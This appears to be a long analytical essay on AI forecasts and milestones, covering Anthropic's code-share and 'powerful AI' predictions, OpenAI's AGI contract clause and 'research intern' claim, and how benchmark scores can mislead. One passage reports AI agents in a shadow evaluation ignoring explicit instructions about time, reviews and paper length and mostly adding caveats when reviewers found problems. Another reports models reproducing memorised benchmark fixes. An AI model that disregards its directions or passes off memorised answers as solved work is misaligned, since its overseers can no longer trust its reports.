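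If "contributions" means merged code, the 90 percent prediction had come true at Anthropic by September 2026, eighteen months after Amodei made it. He had predicted it would take three to six months, and Greenblatt, writing in October 2025, had expected nine to fifteen. It may have come true somewhat earlier, since the May figure was probably too low. Amodei had also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026. If only merged code counts, that did not happen even at Anthropic.

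### Why the share of code is a poor measure of productivity

The blogger John Gruber had marked his calendar to check Amodei's prediction a year later, expecting to find it laughable. But in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he decided that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new code by then. Gruber had no measurements to support this. More usefully, he argued that AI tools were producing programs that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI's share could grow without human programmers writing any less.

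Suppose engineers at a company write 100,000 lines of code a month by hand. AI could reach a 90 percent share by writing 90,000 of those lines for them, which would replace most of their typing. It could also reach 90 percent by adding 900,000 new lines while the engineers type as much as before. The value of those extra lines depends on whether anyone needed them.

Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up 40 percent of the week and AI starts writing every line instantly, the old workload still takes 60 percent of a week. The engineer can do about 1.7 times as much as before, even though AI writes 100 percent of the code. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic has run into it because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues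 (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

In October 2025 Greenblatt guessed that having AI write 90 percent of code would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader replied that if AI wrote 90 percent of merged code, the gain should be at least fourfold, because engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. Anthropic's staff surveys give some support to each view. In late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the merged code, employees estimated that Claude made them 20 to 40 percent faster. In March 2026, 130 members of the research teams compared their output with what they would have produced without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because other research has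 found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

The number of lines per engineer is even harder to interpret. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". For the third quarter, Europa Press reports an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of that, the remaining 10 percent would be more than 4.5 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers are very unlikely to be typing that much more than before, so either Claude's share was well above 90 percent or much of the remainder was code that no human wrote.

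A forecaster who wants to know how close AI is to improving itself without human help needs a measure other than the share of code it writes. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is closer to what the forecaster needs, although it depends on what counts as leading. It is also far lower than Claude's share of code contributions, which passed 90 percent the same month.

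### The "powerful AI" forecast

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national plan for AI. In that submission, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties of powerful AI:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
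- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and web browser.
- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The company summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

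Anthropic was inconsistent about how likely powerful AI was by early 2027. The submission states that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that somebody "will" build it during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Anthropic's public announcement of the submission was more confident, stating that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this prediction to Amodei's essay, which had said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Someone who read only the submission might have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 25 percent, but the announcement implied that it was more likely than not.

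The definition also has a strong and a weak reading. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei required the system to do everything a remote worker can do, and do it better than the most capable humans in the world. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. The list in the submission omits the copies and the speed, and requires only the "ability" to use digital interfaces.

In November 2025 Greenblatt turned the forecast into something that people could check. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

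- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now;
- do virtually all the remote work in scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. He took Anthropic's probability to be about 50 percent and put his own at 6 percent.

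Greenblatt reached his low number mainly by working backwards from March 2027. For powerful AI to arrive then without a sudden breakthrough, AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and do virtually all of their engineering by December. He expected progress to be three or four times slower, with AI making engineers about 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026 and typically completing tasks that take a person nearly a day.

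Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. In March, the researchers' median estimate was four times the output. Even half of that would exceed his December figure, although output and engineering speed are not quite the same. By June, the research group METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, a level the trend Greenblatt relied on did not reach until the end of the year.

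In April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. That forecast covers a different milestone and a later date, so it does not replace his 6 percent for early 2027. In November, he had said he would raise the 6 percent to perhaps 15 if, by June, engineers were about three times as fast and AI usually completed tasks that take a person several weeks. The survey suggests that the first condition was at least nearly met. The second is harder to judge, because AI was doing very long tasks mainly where the results were easy to check.

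### The four properties in December 2026

| Property | What AI can do now | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines | Proves famous open problems in mathematics; less reliable at choosing research directions | In mathematics, but not clearly in most disciplines |
| Every digital interface | Browses the web, runs programs and operates ordinary software; handles text, audio and video | Yes, on the weak reading |
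| Hours, days or weeks of autonomous work | Often completes software tasks that take a person a day or more | For hours and often days; for weeks, mainly where results are easy to check |
| Control of physical equipment | Has run chemistry experiments on robotic equipment since 2023 | Yes, before Anthropic made the forecast |

The forecast looks best in mathematics. Amodei's essay listed proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI would do, and in 2025 many people would have called that the hardest part. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November.

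The evidence on other kinds of research is more mixed. Favaro and Clark describe an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

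Another test measured the models' judgement. Favaro and Clark's team found 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had made a poor choice, and had Claude models suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. These results date from the spring, and newer models may do better.

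The interface and equipment properties are much easier to satisfy. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to robotic laboratory equipment, and it planned and ran reactions. On the weak reading, Anthropic's forecast about physical equipment was therefore true two years before Anthropic made it. The strong reading requires AI to run a laboratory at least as well as the best human scientists.

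The property about long tasks is ambiguous in a different way. Greenblatt points out that "hours, days, or even weeks" could refer to how long a skilled person would need or to how long the AI works without help. An AI system that finishes a month of human work in an afternoon would meet the "weeks" standard under the first reading, but only the "hours" standard under the second.

AI does not yet meet Greenblatt's stricter test. Anthropic said in its prospectus that humans still direct the development of its models. It also warned that it might be about to reach its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, though Europa Press quotes the company as basing this on expectations about future models, not current ones. To meet the test, AI would have to go from leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development to doing virtually all of it within about seven months.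 That would be very fast, but several famous mathematical problems also looked out of reach seven months before AI solved them.

### Amodei's later dates and the case for giving credit

Amodei's later wording moves the date back a little. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which means early 2027 at the soonest, but also "considerably further out". In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that it was likely if AI kept improving with computing power at the established rate for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Anthropic's original forecast was also about two years ahead, so the expected wait became only somewhat shorter in the fifteen months between March 2025 and June 2026. This resembles Musk's habit of keeping the goal a year or two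 away, but the slip so far is perhaps a year, and AI improved a great deal in the meantime.

Greenblatt disputes both predictions but defends Amodei for making them. If critics attack only those who give numbers and dates, companies will stop giving them. Because Amodei gave a number, Greenblatt could check it and argue about what it meant, and outsiders could compare it with a measurement Anthropic later published.

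The Brier score does not measure how late a prediction comes true. Amodei's 65 percent chance of reaching the target by September 2025 scores 0.42 whether AI reached it in 2026 or will reach it in 2040, though the difference matters a great deal to someone making plans. A software company that believed Amodei in March 2025 might have prepared a year or more too early, while one that dismissed him entirely would have been unprepared for tools that, at Anthropic at least, were writing most of the code by the following spring.

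A forecaster whose prediction comes true late deserves less credit if they claim it came true on time. Greenblatt was more troubled by the "absolutely true" claim than by the prediction itself. Anthropic benefits commercially when people think AI is advancing quickly, and its plans for reducing catastrophic risks depend partly on the public trusting what it says about its models. If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2027, he wants the company to admit it, though one failed forecast made with 50 percent confidence would not show that its forecasters are badly calibrated. In the meantime, he suggests that Anthropic predict what its models will do over the next three to twelve months, such as which engineering tasks they will complete alone and how much they will speed up its engineers.

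## OpenAI's milestones: AGI in the Microsoft contract, and the "research intern"

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had a contract worth billions of dollars that gave it rights to OpenAI's technology. For almost seven years, those rights were set to shrink or end when OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. They changed the test twice before removing AGI from the contract in April 2026. By then OpenAI was working towards two other milestones, an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first.

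### The Charter's definition of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more specific than "human-level AI", because it refers to paid work and requires AI to beat people at it. But "most" could be measured by tasks, jobs or wages, and the humans could be average workers or the best in each field.

It also matters whether physical work counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI outperforms people at 90 percent of computer work and 10 percent of all other work, and that computer work makes up 40 percent of the economy. AI would then outperform people at most computer work but only 42 percent of all work.

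OpenAI has also used a looser definition. By 2024, its *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy.

The Charter also contains a promise that depends on what AGI means. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This specifies a probability and a period, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. In March 2025, Anthropic announced that it expected "powerful AI" within about two years, and OpenAI kept competing. Whether that broke the promise depends on whether powerful AI counts as AGI, whether OpenAI believed the forecast, and whether it thought Anthropic was ahead.

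### Who could declare AGI, and who would gain

| Agreement | Who could declare AGI | Test | Effect of a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | The Charter's definition | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | An unpublished definition in the contract | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights and its share of revenue, but keeps a licence until 2032 |
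| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | None | None |

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to cover its costs by licensing "pre-AGI technologies". The later OpenAI declared AGI, the more advanced the models Microsoft would have had rights to. Declaring it early would have let OpenAI withhold its best system from Microsoft and sell it elsewhere, but this was risky because OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers, and its board never did so.

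*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes a December 2024 report on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, because Microsoft would keep its rights until the test was met. OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring early, but according to press reports in 2025, it could no longer do so unless Microsoft agreed that it had met the test.

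The profit test replaced a vague term with a number, but the number measured profit rather than capability. A chatbot that earned enough from advertising would pass even if it could do hardly anyone's job, while a system that could do most jobs would fail if competition pushed its price down to what it cost to run. The test also wasn't fully precise, because a system might have the "ability" to generate profits years before anyone earned them.

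In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft had less to lose than before because it would keep its licence for models and products. The panel kept OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had achieved AGI, but it did not clarify the term for outsiders, because the companies did not publish the definition the panel would apply. In February 2026 they said only that the definition was unchanged.

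Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Neither company now gains anything under the contract from declaring AGI early or late, and the dates and payments that replaced the clause can be verified.

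The clause also made a declaration of AGI weaker evidence for forecasters, because OpenAI had a reason to interpret the term loosely as long as declaring AGI could save it money. A declaration verified by an independent panel would have been better evidence, provided that forecasters knew what the panel was testing.

### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

On October 28, 2025, the day the companies announced the panel, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to aim for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and "define what that means". This goal should be easier to test, because AI research is much narrower than most economically valuable work. It is also especially relevant to risk forecasts, because AI that can do AI research could speed up its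 own development.

However, Altman did not give a test that day. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected the intern to speed up human research significantly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that Altman wanted to run the systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, and warned that "we may totally fail at this goal". None of these descriptions included a task length, a success rate or a limit on human help.

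"Plausible" is about as hard to score as "possible". If OpenAI met the September goal, Altman's Brier score is 0.09 if he meant 70 percent and 0.49 if he meant 30 percent.

In March 2026, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described an intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days.

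OpenAI had therefore set the task length in advance rather than choosing it to fit its results. But it published the rest of the definition only when it announced success, and the definition still didn't include a success rate. Without one, "can carry out" multi-day tasks could describe a system that finishes 20% of them or one that finishes 95%.

### The evidence for the intern

The most widely reported figure in the September post was 3.1, the number of agent-workdays OpenAI's research organisation used for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A researcher who ran four agents for a little over six hours each in one workday would reach 3.1 even if the agents produced nothing useful.

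*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) restated this as "more than three days of research output" for each day that humans worked, a much stronger claim than OpenAI had made. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) was more careful and warned that the figure might sound like the equivalent of three additional researchers.

OpenAI also reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown. Researchers were asking each other for technical help less often. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments had seen attendance fall, and one had stopped holding them. These changes suggest that researchers found agents useful, but they aren't enough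 to show that an agent can do an intern's job.

The success rates are more relevant. According to the methods quoted in *Research acceleration*, a LessWrong discussion, OpenAI analysed a random 2 percent of conversations from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, or at most one working day. The text of the post gives no comparable figure for tasks that take a few days, the hardest in its own definition.

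OpenAI published more precise results in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers had learned to avoid hopeless requests, success rates would have risen even without better agents. They could also have started assigning harder tasks, in which case the figures would understate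 the improvement.

Interns ask for help, so a 35 percent success rate without help may not be as low for an intern as it sounds. If people still had to step in on half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the agents would have succeeded at about 70 percent of those tasks in total, 35 percent alone and 35 percent with help. This is only a rough illustration, because OpenAI had changed its method since September, but it shows how much the success rate depends on whether help is allowed.

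### Did OpenAI meet the goal?

OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements. Some outside commentators welcomed the data but were unsure what they showed. Gear Live (2026) wrote that whether the science had improved was "a separate question" from how much researchers used agents. Willison thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, had become OpenAI's "new AGI". On LessWrong, one reader disliked the post's opening but was glad of some of the information, and another did not understand why the figures differed between graphs.

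Outside researchers have produced more useful evidence by testing agents themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests that a Princeton-led team calls shadow evaluations. The team gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days to work and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

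The agents suggested some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent. When their own AI reviewers found problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

That test came before OpenAI's announcement, and newer models may do better. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach. More importantly, the tasks were open-ended, and OpenAI's definition covers only "well-defined" ones. But the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. A human intern who did that would not be working "under human direction" in the usual sense.

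A sceptic could therefore have scored the goal as missed on the strong reading, which requires an intern-level assistant to finish a project lasting several days with no more help than a good human intern needs. OpenAI has not published a comparison with human interns, and its agents still needed help with most one-day tasks. The weak reading only requires the assistant to complete some multi-day tasks under supervision, and OpenAI's evidence makes it likely that its agents could do that.

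One could also take a reading between these two, in which OpenAI meets its goal if a researcher would choose the model over a human intern. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information before the deadline that he would pick the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. By that standard OpenAI met its goal early, at least for Brown. The weak reading also favours OpenAI, and interns do work under supervision, so a fair judge would probably count the goal as met, though the judge would be choosing the test after seeing the results.

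OpenAI could have avoided the problem by publishing a test like this in October 2025:

- Laboratories outside OpenAI supply 100 well-defined research tasks, each of which takes a skilled researcher two to five days.
- The AI system and a group of human research interns each attempt every task.
- A supervisor may spend up to an hour helping with each attempt, whether by the AI system or an intern.
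- Outside researchers accept or reject each result without knowing who produced it.
- OpenAI meets its goal if a system it was using by September 30, 2026 has an acceptance rate no more than 10 percentage points below the interns' rate.
- If nobody has run the test by the end of 2026, OpenAI may not claim that it met the goal.

The 10-point margin allows for luck. If the reviewers tend to accept 60 percent of the interns' work, a system that is equally good would pass about 93 percent of the time, and one whose true acceptance rate is 20 points lower would pass about 7 percent. If the tasks take three days on average, five interns could finish them in a twelve-week summer. Paying them would be a modest expense for a company whose median researcher, according to EconoTimes, was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026.

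### A full AI researcher by March 2028

The 2028 goal is not yet due, so OpenAI still has time to define it more clearly. Descriptions differ on how much human involvement the goal allows. In October 2025, The Decoder described Pachocki's aim as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent research projects. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean original research from start to finish. In September 2026, OpenAI described a system that can "work under human supervision" to advance AI and its safety. Kahn expects the system to set its own research questions and to need less human input than current agents do.

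Supervision could mean that a person approves expensive or dangerous experiments, or that a person chooses the question, spots the errors and decides which results to believe. OpenAI has good safety reasons to keep people involved, but if those people do most of the thinking, the system is only a better intern. OpenAI would meet a weak reading of the goal if its system produced one respectable paper with help, while a strong reading would require the system to do the work of OpenAI's own research staff.

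A larger shadow evaluation could settle the matter. Forty research groups outside OpenAI would each contribute an unpublished project on AI or AI safety. Half would give the system their research question, and the other half would name only the general field, so the system would have to choose what to study. The system would have 60 days and the same computing budget as the human group. People could block unsafe actions but could not suggest ideas or correct mistakes.

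Specialists who had not worked on the projects would then rerun the main experiments and compare each pair of papers without knowing which one the system wrote. OpenAI would meet the goal if, by March 31, 2028, the specialists had judged the system's paper at least as good as the other in ten or more of the twenty projects with a set question and ten or more of the twenty without one.

The Princeton team's agents failed an easier version of this test twice. Two failures are weak evidence, because a system that passes half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The team's views may also have influenced the design, since its leaders are known for doubting that AI progress will be explosive. They acknowledge this and deliberately chose some collaborators who disagree with them.

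Recent progress makes the 2028 goal look more realistic than those failures suggest. On tasks of four to eight hours, the ratio of unaided successes to all other outcomes rose from 0.15 in March to 0.54 in October. If the ratio kept multiplying at that rate, agents would complete about 92 percent of such tasks without help by March 2028. That forecast assumes researchers keep delegating the same kinds of task. Even if it is right, a system that reliably finishes a day's work could still be bad at choosing what to work on.

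Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR is finding such progress harder to track. METR has also begun to check companies' claims from outside. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and the estimate does not cover research with less clear goals.

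For that kind of research, the best evidence from OpenAI is what its researchers say about where their ideas come from. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November update still complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop". They said that humans had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

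## Benchmark scores and hours of autonomous work in product announcements

OpenAI announced its research intern without naming a test that an outsider could run. Product launches look more rigorous because companies usually publish a table of benchmark scores for a new model, often to one decimal place, and sometimes the number of hours it worked without help. But each figure depends on choices that the headline leaves out, such as how many tries the model got. Companies also sum up the scores in phrases like "PhD-level", which describe a much wider range of abilities than any benchmark tests.

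### From an exam score to "PhD-level"

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a web search. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model got about 77 percent of them right, against about 70 percent for experts with PhDs. OpenAI's chart described the questions as "PhD-level", and the company cautioned that o1 was better than a PhD only at some of the problems a PhD should be able to solve. In August 2025, Sam Altman applied the phrase to a model when he compared talking to GPT-5 with talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic.

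The weak reading of "PhD-level" is that a model answers exam questions as well as people with doctorates do. The strong reading is that it could do those people's jobs, which include deciding what to study and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Even the best models can fit the weak reading without fitting the strong one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models some of its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

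A company can choose from hundreds of benchmarks, and it has little reason to advertise the ones where its model does badly. Many benchmarks are also poor measures of the quality they are supposed to test. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, that researchers define in different ways. Only about 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests matter because benchmarks are often small. On a benchmark with 198 questions, chance alone can move a score of 77 percent by about six points either way, so a rival model that scores 80 percent may not be better.

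### Attempts, computing time and tools

A company also decides how many tries the model gets. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a benchmark's problems when it has one try at each. If it has a 10 percent chance on every problem and the tries are independent, it will solve about 57 percent of the problems at least once in eight tries, because the probability of failing a given problem eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. But if it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the others, it will still solve only 10 percent with eight tries.

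Real models fall between these extremes. By OpenAI's figures, its o3-mini model solved about 9 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on one try. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* puts the same model's score at 20 percent with eight tries, and at 32 percent when it could use a Python tool to run calculations.

Counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds is reasonable when there is a way to identify the right answer. A mathematician with proof-checking software can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one proof that works. Someone who asks about a drug interaction and can't tell which of eight different answers is right gains nothing from the extra attempts.

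Developers can also raise a score by having a model generate many answers to each problem and then selecting one. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with one answer per problem and 83 percent when it submitted the most common of 64 answers. The score rose to 93 percent when a scoring program chose from 1,000 answers. More computing can also raise scores. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

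A laboratory that wants to know the most its model can do should test it with tools and plenty of time, and so should anyone assessing whether the model is dangerous. A customer who wants to know what the standard product will do on the first try needs a score from a single attempt with that product.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of more than 25 percent on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2 percent. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the public version after its release in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that this version scored about 10 percent.

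Both numbers can be right. Epoch noted that the two tests may have used different problems, since an earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 and a later one 290. The models also differed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, as saying that every version of o3 on sale used less computing power than the one the foundation had tested in December. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the public model for speed and practical use. OpenAI had disclosed in December that the high score took a lot of computing power, and its chart also showed a lower score close to the one Epoch later measured.

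OpenAI's claim was true on the weak reading, since some version of o3, with enough computing power, had solved a quarter of some version of FrontierMath. But the strong reading implied that customers would be able to buy a model that did so, and in April they couldn't. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the public o3 came behind two smaller OpenAI models in Epoch's results, the better of which scored between 15 and 19 percent.

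OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark caused further suspicion. Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, and admitted that it had not been clear enough about this with the contributing mathematicians. There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders had less reason to trust a score that OpenAI had measured itself on a benchmark it owned.

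The score affected what well-informed people expected. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead developer, told its writer the day after the announcement that he expected o3 to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad. The writer had been "really freaked out" by the score but later decided that both of them had overreacted, since the much smaller o3-mini did about as well with a few extra tries. Glazer was wrong about o3. When independent testers gave it the 2025 Olympiad problems, it earned about 17 percent of the marks, too few for a bronze medal. But that same month, seven months after his prediction, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Later models have also long since passed both of o3's FrontierMath scores.

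### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating that put its Maverick model second on the site. The rating belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had not released.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version of Maverick to appeal to human voters. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Maverick that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model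 falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, found that Meta had also privately tested 27 models on the site before the launch. Choosing the highest score from private tests inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each got a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high.

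This case is more misleading than o3's. More computing lets a model solve harder problems, so o3's higher score showed something about what AI could do. A model that wins votes with longer answers may be no more capable, and a forecaster who took Maverick's second place as evidence of Meta's progress would have been badly misled.

### SWE-bench Verified

For programming, companies most often quoted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before the problem was fixed, then writes a fix. It solves the problem if its fix passes hidden tests.

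OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and had three experts check every problem. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two flaws that distort the scores in opposite directions.

Flawed tests made the scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82, which make up 16 percent of the benchmark. Some tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for fixes to different bugs. If no model could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest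 possible score without it would be about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

Some models' scores were too high because the models had seen benchmark problems or their solutions in training. Both are on the public internet, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about the option from a later version of the software.

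OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon the benchmark, because the 80.9 percent score was from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model as well as its rivals' models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

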